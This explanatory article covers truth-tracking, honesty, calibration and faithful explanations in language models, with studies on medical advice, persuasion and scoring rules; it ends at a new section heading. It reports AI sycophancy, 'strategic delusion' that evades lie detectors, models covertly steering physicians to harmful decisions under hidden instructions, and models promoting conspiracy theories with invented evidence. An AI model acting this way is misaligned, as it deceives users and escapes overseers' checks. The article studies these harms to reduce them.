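# Explainability and truth-tracking in language models as ways to reduce harm from AI

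## What it means for a language model to track the truth and to be explainable

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tracks the truth to the extent that its answers depend on the facts. A model that does this would answer differently if the facts were different, but would give the same answer if only the wording of the question or the person asking changed. A model is explainable to the extent that people can find out the real causes of its answers. Researchers want both properties because people act on what these models tell them, so false answers or hidden reasons can do harm.

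The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "truth-tracking" into the theory of knowledge in 1981. Explainability comes from computer science, and its vocabulary is newer and less settled. The two properties are independent, because a model can give a false explanation of how it reached a right answer or an accurate explanation of how it reached a wrong one.

### How a model produces an answer

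A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it computes these probabilities.

Developers set a language model's weights in stages. During pretraining, they adjust the weights on a very large body of human writing until the model gives high probability to the token that came next in the text. This favors true statements only indirectly, because people write down many true things. People also write down superstitions, and a model that imitates human writing well repeats those too. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model,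 which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

The next stage is training by reward, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's ratings, often through a second model that predicts them. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a checker, such as a proof verifier or a set of software tests. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues for keeping these two sources of reward distinct. Ratings train a model to win approval, and people may approve of wrong answers. A checker can also be incomplete or wrong, but it trains the model toward a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

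Each time the model runs, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The model computes new activations for every prompt, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers with access to a model can record its activations and even change them partway through a run, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

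Many recent models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links significant gains in mathematics, coding and science to systems that use extra computation on such intermediate steps. The chain of thought feeds back into the model, so it can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced the answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) warns that it remains unclear how well the written reasoning matches the output.

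The model's weights stop changing after training, so a later event can affect an answer only if information about it gets into the prompt, such as a document the user pastes in, a page from a search engine, or a measurement from a tool.

### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick wanted to know what separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. Suppose a man has excellent evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford. The colleague doesn't, but a stranger sitting in the same room does. The man's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and rests on good evidence, and he still doesn't know it. Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, adds two conditions to true belief. For a person S and a claim p:

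- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers call the condition about falsehood sensitivity and the condition about truth adherence. A true belief that meets both tracks the truth.

The Ford case fails the sensitivity condition, because if nobody in the office had owned a Ford, the man would still have thought that his colleague did. Adherence concerns nearby situations in which p stays true while other things differ slightly, so it requires more than that p is true and S believes it. Nozick needs it for a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. He passes sensitivity, because he wouldn't have the belief if he were out of the tank. But he fails adherence, because the operators could just as well have given him some other belief while he was in it. In a more ordinary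 case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, newspapers report the killing of a dictator, then all of them falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but only by luck, because he would have believed the denials like everybody else if he had seen them.

To carry this over to a language model it helps to drop belief and talk about assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defends that move: one can assess an output as a claim to knowledge without attributing any mental states to the system. The conditions then become:

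- Sensitivity: if p were false, the model, answering the same question with the same sources and tools, would not assert p.
- Adherence: if p were true and only incidental things were different, such as the phrasing or the opinion the user lets slip, the model would still assert p.

*The Polite Liar* gives an example of a model failing to track the truth, in which it states "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. Even if the package does arrive on Tuesday, the answer fails the sensitivity condition, because the model would have said the same thing if the package had been delayed.

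Whether a language model tracks the truth depends on its sources and tools, and on the kind of question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Nozick made tracking relative to the method by which a person forms a belief, and a model's methods vary more than a person's. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, a sample with a different amount of lead would have produced a different sentence. But if a model working from text alone writes the sentence because such numbers suit a laboratory report, the amount of lead in the sample cannot affect what it writes.

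For old and well-recorded facts, a model's answers depend on the facts by way of its training text. If Lyon were the capital of France, books would have listed Lyon as the capital, and a model trained on them would give that answer. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability and says it holds only if the people who wrote the text corrected it against the facts. Writers of propaganda also correct their text, but to match the party line, and a model trained on that text learns the party line just as readily.

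A model's answers can also track something other than the truth. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, and Reynolds describes it as accurate tracking of the wrong target. Evans and colleagues similarly define an AI "lie" as a statement that, across many slightly altered situations, would vary with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts.

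Neither adherence nor sensitivity is much use alone. A model that answered yes to every question would satisfy adherence on each true claim, and a model that never asserted anything would satisfy sensitivity. Deciding what counts as incidental takes judgement. A bare "are you sure?" shouldn't change the model's answer, but a document that contradicts the answer perhaps should. If the user is a toxicologist, her disagreement is some evidence.

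Most epistemologists reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), chiefly because of what it implies about sceptical scenarios. Suppose knowledge does require sensitivity, and George has two hands. If he lost them, he would stop believing that he had them, so he can know that he has hands. But if a demon had taken his hands and were deceiving him about it, he would still believe that there was no such demon, so he can't know that there isn't one. It seems absurd that he could know the first thing but not the second. This is a serious problem for a definition of knowledge, but a small one if sensitivity is only meant to be a useful property for answers to have. Reynolds also leaves the analysis of knowledge aside, using "truth-tracking" to mean patterned support for getting things right. A model that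 relies on retrieved documents does face a similar problem in practice, because it can't detect just by reading them that somebody has forged all of them consistently.

Asking what a model would have answered if the truth were different makes no sense in mathematics, because 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who defends safety, a rival to sensitivity, handles such cases by asking whether the same method would lead to a false belief about a different proposition. For a model, that means testing other products, such as 17 × 25 and 18 × 24. A model that has memorised only one product will soon get others wrong.

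### Truthful, honest, calibrated and truth-seeking

Tracking is hard to establish because it concerns answers the model never gave. Several neighbouring terms describe things that are easier to check or to train for. Evans and colleagues define three of them as implications that hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
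- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system must be truthful, but a truthful system need not be either honest or undeluded. In a call for research proposals, Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round in order to do better on science quizzes. The system's statement is truthful but dishonest. A system that has no beliefs and never speaks meets the definitions of all three terms, so a truthful model may be ignorant or reticent. In practice, researchers treat these properties as matters of degree and call a model "truthful" if it rarely states falsehoods.

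A model can be honest only if it has something like beliefs, and it is disputed whether models do. An account of honesty should also allow for a model having no opinion. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a claim as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it beyond some threshold, as false if that knowledge supports the negation beyond a threshold, and otherwise as neither. When a claim is neither, the honest answer is "I don't know".

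A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. This confidence must be about whether the claim is true, which is different from the probability the model assigns to a string of words. The probability it assigns to "next week it will rain" depends on both the chance of rain and the chance that someone would phrase it that way. A model is truth-seeking if it revises opinions it learned in training when the evidence goes against them.

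An invented case shows how these can differ. A town well contains too much lead. According to the town's web pages, which were in the model's pretraining data, the water is safe. A user asks the model whether the water is safe to drink and attaches last month's laboratory report, which shows lead above the legal limit.

- An honest answer that isn't truthful: "Yes." The model learned from the web pages that the water is safe, ignored the report, and stated what it had learned.
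- A truthful answer that isn't honest: "No." The model still leans toward "safe", but cautious answers about drinking water earned more reward in training.
- A calibrated answer: "Probably, about 70%." This is fine if seven in ten such claims turn out true. The well is one of the other three.
- A truth-seeking answer: "The town calls it safe, but a recent measurement counts for more than an undated web page, so don't drink it until someone has tested it again."

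Calibration can't be judged from a single answer, and a perfectly calibrated model can be completely insensitive to the facts of each case. If 70% of the country's wells are safe, a model that gives every well a 70% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated, but its answer about any particular well doesn't depend on whether that well is safe.

The truth-seeking answer follows an idea in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, which imagines a chatbot of 1543 trained on church texts. An honest version answers that Copernicus is wrong, because that is what it learned. A truth-seeking version gives astronomical observations more weight than papal announcements. The difficulty, as the essay concedes, is knowing when to do this, since a model can't challenge everything it has learned on every occasion. Probability theory offers a partial criterion. A reasoner who handles evidence properly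 cannot expect to be swayed in a known direction:

expected later confidence = present confidence

If an observer can predict from a model's starting opinion alone which way its reasoning will move that opinion, something besides evidence is influencing the reasoning. The essay lists seven such failings, including confirmation bias, and reports that training to improve one measure failed to improve another, or made it worse, about half the time. This suggests that truth-seeking is more like a set of loosely related skills than a single quantity.

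Evans and colleagues argue for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. Checking honesty requires finding out what a system believes, and a developer who wanted a model that could lie undetected could build one whose internals nobody can read. Honesty is also hard to check in systems with many parts. A company spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, and a network of AI systems could similarly produce falsehoods without any identifiable part stating something it disbelieves.

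They describe a loophole called "strategic delusion". Training might reward a model for saying something false, such as that a firm's product is harmless, while penalising it for saying things it doesn't believe. A model that tells the truth then misses the reward, while one that believes the falsehood can state it without penalty and get the reward. Training therefore pushes the model toward believing the falsehood, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't catch this. A developer might even induce the delusion deliberately and activate it only in conversations where it is advantageous.

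A truthfulness standard closes this loophole, but it requires somebody to know what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose banning only "negligent" falsehoods, statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. That seems workable where good evidence exists. The ban is hard to apply to questions nobody can check, and there honesty may be the best standard available, if anyone can measure it. Evans and colleagues would include honesty certification in a wider truthfulness standard, and object only to relying on it alone.

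### Faithful and plausible explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues use "local explainability" for explaining one particular output and "mechanistic interpretability" for working out the computation inside the model. They give the local kind a formula. Let f be the model and x the prompt. A local explanation is a simpler function g, one that a person can follow, which makes this sum as small as possible:

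(mismatch between f and g on prompts near x) + λ × (complexity of g)

The number λ sets how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. The formula shows why a readable explanation of a large model will leave things out. But it doesn't require g to reach its answers the way the model does, so g can match the model's answers on every prompt near x without explaining how the model produces them.

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, following *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A program that learns to write explanations by copying human-written ones will produce plausible text, but the explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation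 may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying reasons are the ones the model used.

Nobody can test faithfulness by judging how good explanations sound, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can help users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answers. Testers also shouldn't compare an explanation with the reasons a person would give for the correct answer, because wrong answers have causes too, and those are often the most worth knowing.

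Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation, and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it. The paper cites work from 2018 on explanation methods whose output stays the same when researchers randomise the model's weights, which means that the output doesn't describe the model.

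### Causes and justifications

The word "reason" can mean either the cause of an answer or the evidence that justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. She has good evidence for her belief, but that evidence isn't why she believes it. Similarly, a language model can cite a sound study for an answer it would have given anyway to please the user.

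Whether someone needs the justification for a model's answer or its cause depends on what they are deciding. Somebody deciding whether to drink from the well needs the justification, and if she can read the laboratory report herself, it hardly matters how the model reached its answer. The cause matters to somebody deciding whether to rely on the model for the next thousand wells, because it determines the model's answers about those wells.

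The well, whose water is unsafe, gives all four combinations of true or false answer with faithful or unfaithful explanation.

| Model's answer | Reason it gives | Actual cause | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | The laboratory report | The laboratory report | True answer, faithful explanation |
| "Unsafe" | The laboratory report | The user sounded worried | True answer, unfaithful explanation |
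| "Safe" | The town's web page | The town's web page | False answer, faithful explanation |
| "Safe" | The town's web page | The user hoped to hear "safe" | False answer, unfaithful explanation |

The worried user's case is the hardest to catch because the answer is true, the report is genuine and supports it, and an expert reviewer would approve both. An experiment can expose the fault by rewording the question cheerfully and leaving the report attached. The model's answer then changes to "safe". The model that relied on the web page and reports doing so is also wrong, but somebody can fix its error by correcting the page or by training the model to prefer newer measurements.

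Explainability and truth-tracking are also independent in whole systems. A program whose only rule is "call every well safe" is fully explainable, but its answers don't depend on whether a well is contaminated. A large network trained on thousands of laboratory results might track contamination very well even if nobody can explain how.

Truth-tracking and explainability overlap when a model explains itself, because a self-explanation is a claim about the model. A model that was truthful about everything, including itself, would have to give faithful self-explanations, and Evans and colleagues expect that the ability to explain its judgements will make it easier for a system to be truthful about its internal workings. But while developers can check a model's claims about wells against laboratory results, it is much harder to find correct answers for checking its claims about its own workings.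 Success in training a model to be right about the world is therefore weak evidence that it is right about itself.

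## Which harms truthful and explainable models could reduce

Anyone who wants to make a language model truthful or explainable has to choose which harm to reduce, because that determines which property matters and how reliable it must be. A patient who acts on a chatbot's medical advice needs it to be right and complete, but doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it. The advice can be useful if it is wrong less often than whatever the patient would otherwise rely on. A company that suspects its AI agent of sabotage needs to know what actually caused the agent's actions. A method for exposing deception has to meet a higher standard, because the model may word its output to defeat the method.

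### False and incomplete answers

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI medical advice could injure someone, using a benchmark built from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Specialists chose ten variants of each case that changed its details but not the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Three physicians rated each action a doctor might plausibly take on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly needed. A model can err by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a needed one, and the error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it so. Another language model marks the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

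In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored worse, advised giving it more slowly and with protective drugs.

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the rates from the July 2026 version of the study:

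| Source of advice | Share of cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Clinical tools | AMBOSS LiSA 2.9%, Doximity Ask 4.8%, Glass Health 5.4%, OpenEvidence 5.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 9.8%, GPT-5.5 8.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 9.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.8%, MedGemma 27B 14.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.6%, MedGemma 1.5 4B 21.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 13.6%, Opus 4.7 14.8%, Sonnet 5 15.3%, Opus 4.8 15.4%, Sonnet 4.6 16.6% |
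| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 397B 14.8% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 15.3%, Kimi K2.6 15.4% |
| DeepSeek | R1 15.4%, V4 Pro 19.0% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 16.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 20.9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

These figures come from cases hard enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion. The marking is also strict, and often counts an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. The figures therefore don't mean that one in ten answers to everyday health questions is dangerous. With only 100 underlying cases, small differences between models mean little. Every system did better than doing nothing, which matters for patients who can't see a specialist.

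More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A truthful model can still fail to mention a test the patient needs. Adherence would reduce this harm. It is the half of truth-tracking that requires a model to assert a claim when it is true. Wu and colleagues also found that every model scored worse on the variants, although the right advice hadn't changed, which is a direct failure of adherence.

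The clinical tools search medical literature and guidelines and base their answers on what they find. That may be why they did best, but their developers have probably also tuned them to give complete medical advice. A prompt asking for completeness improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, though the latter stayed ahead. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that OpenEvidence's chief executive disputes Doximity's score and objects to re-tests. The dispute matters little, since Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four tools.

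Doctors may also fail to use good advice from AI. In a randomized study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and those of the model alone. Explanations might help doctors decide which recommendations to adopt, though the study didn't test this. Lazarus reports that in January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration loosened its oversight of such tools on condition that doctors can independently check the AI's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation would undermine that check.

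### Persuasion that misleads

A model that knows the facts can still do harm if it argues for falsehoods on request. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and rated it again. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Another AI system with web access fact-checked the theories and classed 91% of them as false.

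The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the conspiracy theory | Average change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
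| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The truth was not inherently more persuasive. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, about as much as arguing for it raised belief. In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it.

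The accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did comply, it was 64% as persuasive as the standard model. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to support it.

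After a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But such a correction requires people to know that the model misled them, and outside an experiment there may be nobody to tell them.

### Misconduct that nobody notices

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 225 physicians who had no such warning. All were experienced in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain and nerve conditions, and they made decisions on anonymized cases with a model's help. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them toward correct options and the other to steer them toward harmful ones.

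Physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted points with the helpful instructions and at 49% with the harmful ones. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two suspected systematic steering.

The physicians could read everything the model told them and had the expertise to judge it, but they didn't know it had instructions to favor one option over another. A faithful explanation would have named those instructions, while one that was only plausible would have helped steer the physicians. How much a faithful explanation would have helped is unknown, because the experiment depended on keeping the instructions secret. The researchers also gave the model its harmful aim, so the result doesn't show how often models develop such aims by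 themselves.

Reducing this harm requires the most reliable explanations, because a method that explains 95% of ordinary answers faithfully may still fail on exactly the answers a deceptive model would disguise. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor trained to explain claims instead of imitating them, is an attempt to avoid building models that have goals to hide.

### The case for a truthfulness standard

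Laws against lying usually depend on an intention to deceive, and it is unclear how that applies to a model. Evans and colleagues therefore want rules about what AI systems say. They considered but rejected a rule against damaging falsehoods, because proving damage means tracing events long after the conversation, and people often don't know they have been deceived. They argue that high standards should be easier to impose on AI than on people, since software can monitor AI statements automatically and few people would defend a machine's right to lie. AI lies may also do more harm, because a single system could tell personalized lies to millions of people.

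The proposed ban on negligent falsehoods, meaning those that AI systems of the time should have recognized, could become stricter as systems improve. An adjudication body would rule on challenged statements, and a certification body would assess whether systems are robustly truthful. Industry or government could set up these bodies.

The conspiracy experiments suggest such a standard can work for at least some falsehoods. A plain instruction cut GPT-4o's false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model must have been able to recognize many of them as doubtful. Making those claims anyway is close to what Evans and colleagues mean by negligence. However, NOHARM shows that a ban on false statements doesn't cover advice that a model leaves out.

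Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry about errors that most adjudicators would consider too small to address. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain slight inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do no measurable damage, but they expect millions of them to degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform. They find that existing duties to tell the truth in European Union law are limited and mostly sector-specific. They see the most promising precedent in a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

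They propose a legal duty on developers to minimize careless speech. Developers would align models with reliable sources through open, democratic processes and draw on a wider range of sources. The duty would cover subtle distortions that a ban on egregious falsehoods would miss, but it would be harder to enforce because, as they acknowledge, these harms are hard to measure. They describe language models as "incidental truth tellers", which are right only by chance. That description now looks too strong, because GPT-4o could tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow an instruction to prefer the true ones.

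### Misuse and misleading truths

Accurate models can be used to cause harm. A correct recipe for a poison is more dangerous than a wrong one, and a truthfulness standard would not stop a model from giving it, so developers need other safeguards for dangerous information. The standard is more useful against an operator who orders a model to deceive its users. In the physicians' experiment, the same model gave both good and harmful guidance, so its medical knowledge did not protect users. A standard would have to apply whatever the system's instructions are. GPT-5.2's behavior shows that a developer can partly achieve this, but anyone able to retrain a model can remove its safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

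A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Costello and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's claims in favor of conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, participants' belief in the conspiracy theories rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The model could select suggestive facts, leave out context and let the participant draw the false conclusion, which fact-checkers would miss if they examined one sentence at a time.

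The accuracy instruction still weakened the effect considerably, so checking individual claims is worthwhile. A stricter standard would also cover the conclusion a model argues for. A model that argues for whichever side its operator picks isn't tracking the truth of that conclusion, even if its supporting facts are accurate. Testers can detect this by reversing the instruction and seeing whether the model argues the opposite just as readily.

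### Who decides what is true

Any institution that judges truth will make mistakes, and a government could use it for propaganda or censorship. To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues would limit the rules to egregious untruths, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, avoid binding adjudicators closely to past rulings, and keep the rules from spreading to human speech. These limits would help, but a government trying to take control of the adjudicator could remove them.

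One test case is "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 on the language models that US federal agencies buy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its "truth-seeking" principle, which requires models to be truthful when users seek facts, to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty. Few people would object to that, but the order also requires "ideological neutrality", under which models must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so the government used its opponents' views as the example of bias.

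The order remains in force, but agencies are applying it differently. In a memo of October 20, 2026, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates that purchasing officials can adapt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has softened its contract terms. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to its draft, including to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on October 19 mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective.

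Public comment therefore removed much of the political language, which is some evidence that capture isn't inevitable. But the government kept considerable discretion. It may test models for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend a model's use at any time. The government is both customer and judge, so it lacks the independence that an adjudication body would need. A company that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to train its models to produce what it guesses the testers will like.

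Publishing the test questions and the expected answers would make abuse easier to spot. Some tests don't need an official answer. For example, a tester can ask the same factual question once as a conservative and once as a progressive, and check whether the model gives both the same facts. This would expose a model that adjusts its facts to its audience, but not one that tells everyone the same falsehood.

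## Testing whether a model's answers follow the truth

To catch a false answer that a model gives everyone, a tester needs questions whose answers she already knows. She asks them, allows "I don't know" as an answer, uses a scoring rule that doesn't reward guessing, and checks the model's calibration. These steps measure how often the model is right, but not whether its answers depend on the facts, which she can test only by changing the facts and asking again.

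### Questions, and the option not to answer

A good test question has one answer that the evidence settles. It should also come from the field where people will use the model, since a model that is reliable about capital cities can still be wrong about wells. Questions about events after training ended are especially useful, because the model can't have memorized the answers.

Most well-known benchmarks give a model no reason to admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Under grading like this, a guess can raise the score and never lowers it, which encourages developers to build models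 that guess.

### A score that makes guessing unprofitable

The remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points off for wrong answers. In the version that Kalai and colleagues propose, the tester picks a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1 and scores each reply as follows:

- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

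p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when the model's confidence, p, is above the threshold, t, and negative when it is below. At t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) misprints this penalty as 2, which would make the expected score positive above about 67% confidence.) The worse the harm from a wrong answer, the higher t should be.

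Suppose two models get the same 100 questions, each about whether a particular well's water is within the legal limit for lead. They also get a folder of documents on each well, but in some folders the documents are too old or incomplete to settle the question. Model A answers 70 questions and declines 30. Model B gives the same 70 answers, guesses on the other 30, and gets 15 of those guesses right.

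| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 75 − 75 = 0 |

Model B wins on accuracy, but under the penalty it does no better than a model that never answers.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, it scores −56 per 100 questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, so its lower accuracy wasn't due to having less knowledge.

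Whether a fix looks like an improvement can also depend on the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers differed. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score per question from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer.

The tester should state the scoring rule in the prompt, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given. When Kalai and colleagues did this with four leading models of late 2025, the models abstained more as the penalty rose in all cases but one. They still abstained too little, and with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have got by declining every question.

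A high rate of abstention doesn't prove that a model is applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open models, mostly small ones with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the threshold t set at 0.75, adding one line that told the small models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

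Testers should run the same questions at several thresholds. If a model follows the rule and its confidence stays the same, it never declines a question at a low threshold and then answers it at a higher one. One of Moon's models was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions. Testers should also try several prompts before concluding that a model can't follow the rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, but 13 of 20 alternative prompts made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

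The rule also can't give a model an accurate estimate of p, its chance of being correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, which provides an incentive but not the estimate. Calibration tests check whether a model's estimates are accurate.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, the tester asks the model how confident it is in each answer, then groups the answers by confidence. Suppose Model A gives 40 answers with 95% confidence and gets 38 right, and gives its other 30 answers with 80% confidence and gets 22 right. The 95% group is exactly calibrated. In the 80% group, a calibrated model would average 24 right, but a shortfall of two could easily be chance. A useful check needs hundreds of answers in each group.

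Calibration alone is a poor measure of how good a model is. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. The Brier score is better because it rewards both good calibration and telling true claims from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability the model reports for each claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better.

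If a claim has probability q of being true, the expected score for reporting r is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The model's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. At q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1. Developers can use the same property in training by basing the reward on the Brier score.

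The perfectly calibrated model from earlier, which gave every well a 70% chance of being safe, has a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose another model uses the laboratory reports to sort the wells into two groups, giving each well in one group a 95% chance of being safe and each well in the other a 5% chance. If it is calibrated on both groups, it scores about 0.05. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. On forecasting questions, where nobody can look up the answer, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives a score of 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters.

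### Changing the fact, then changing the opinion

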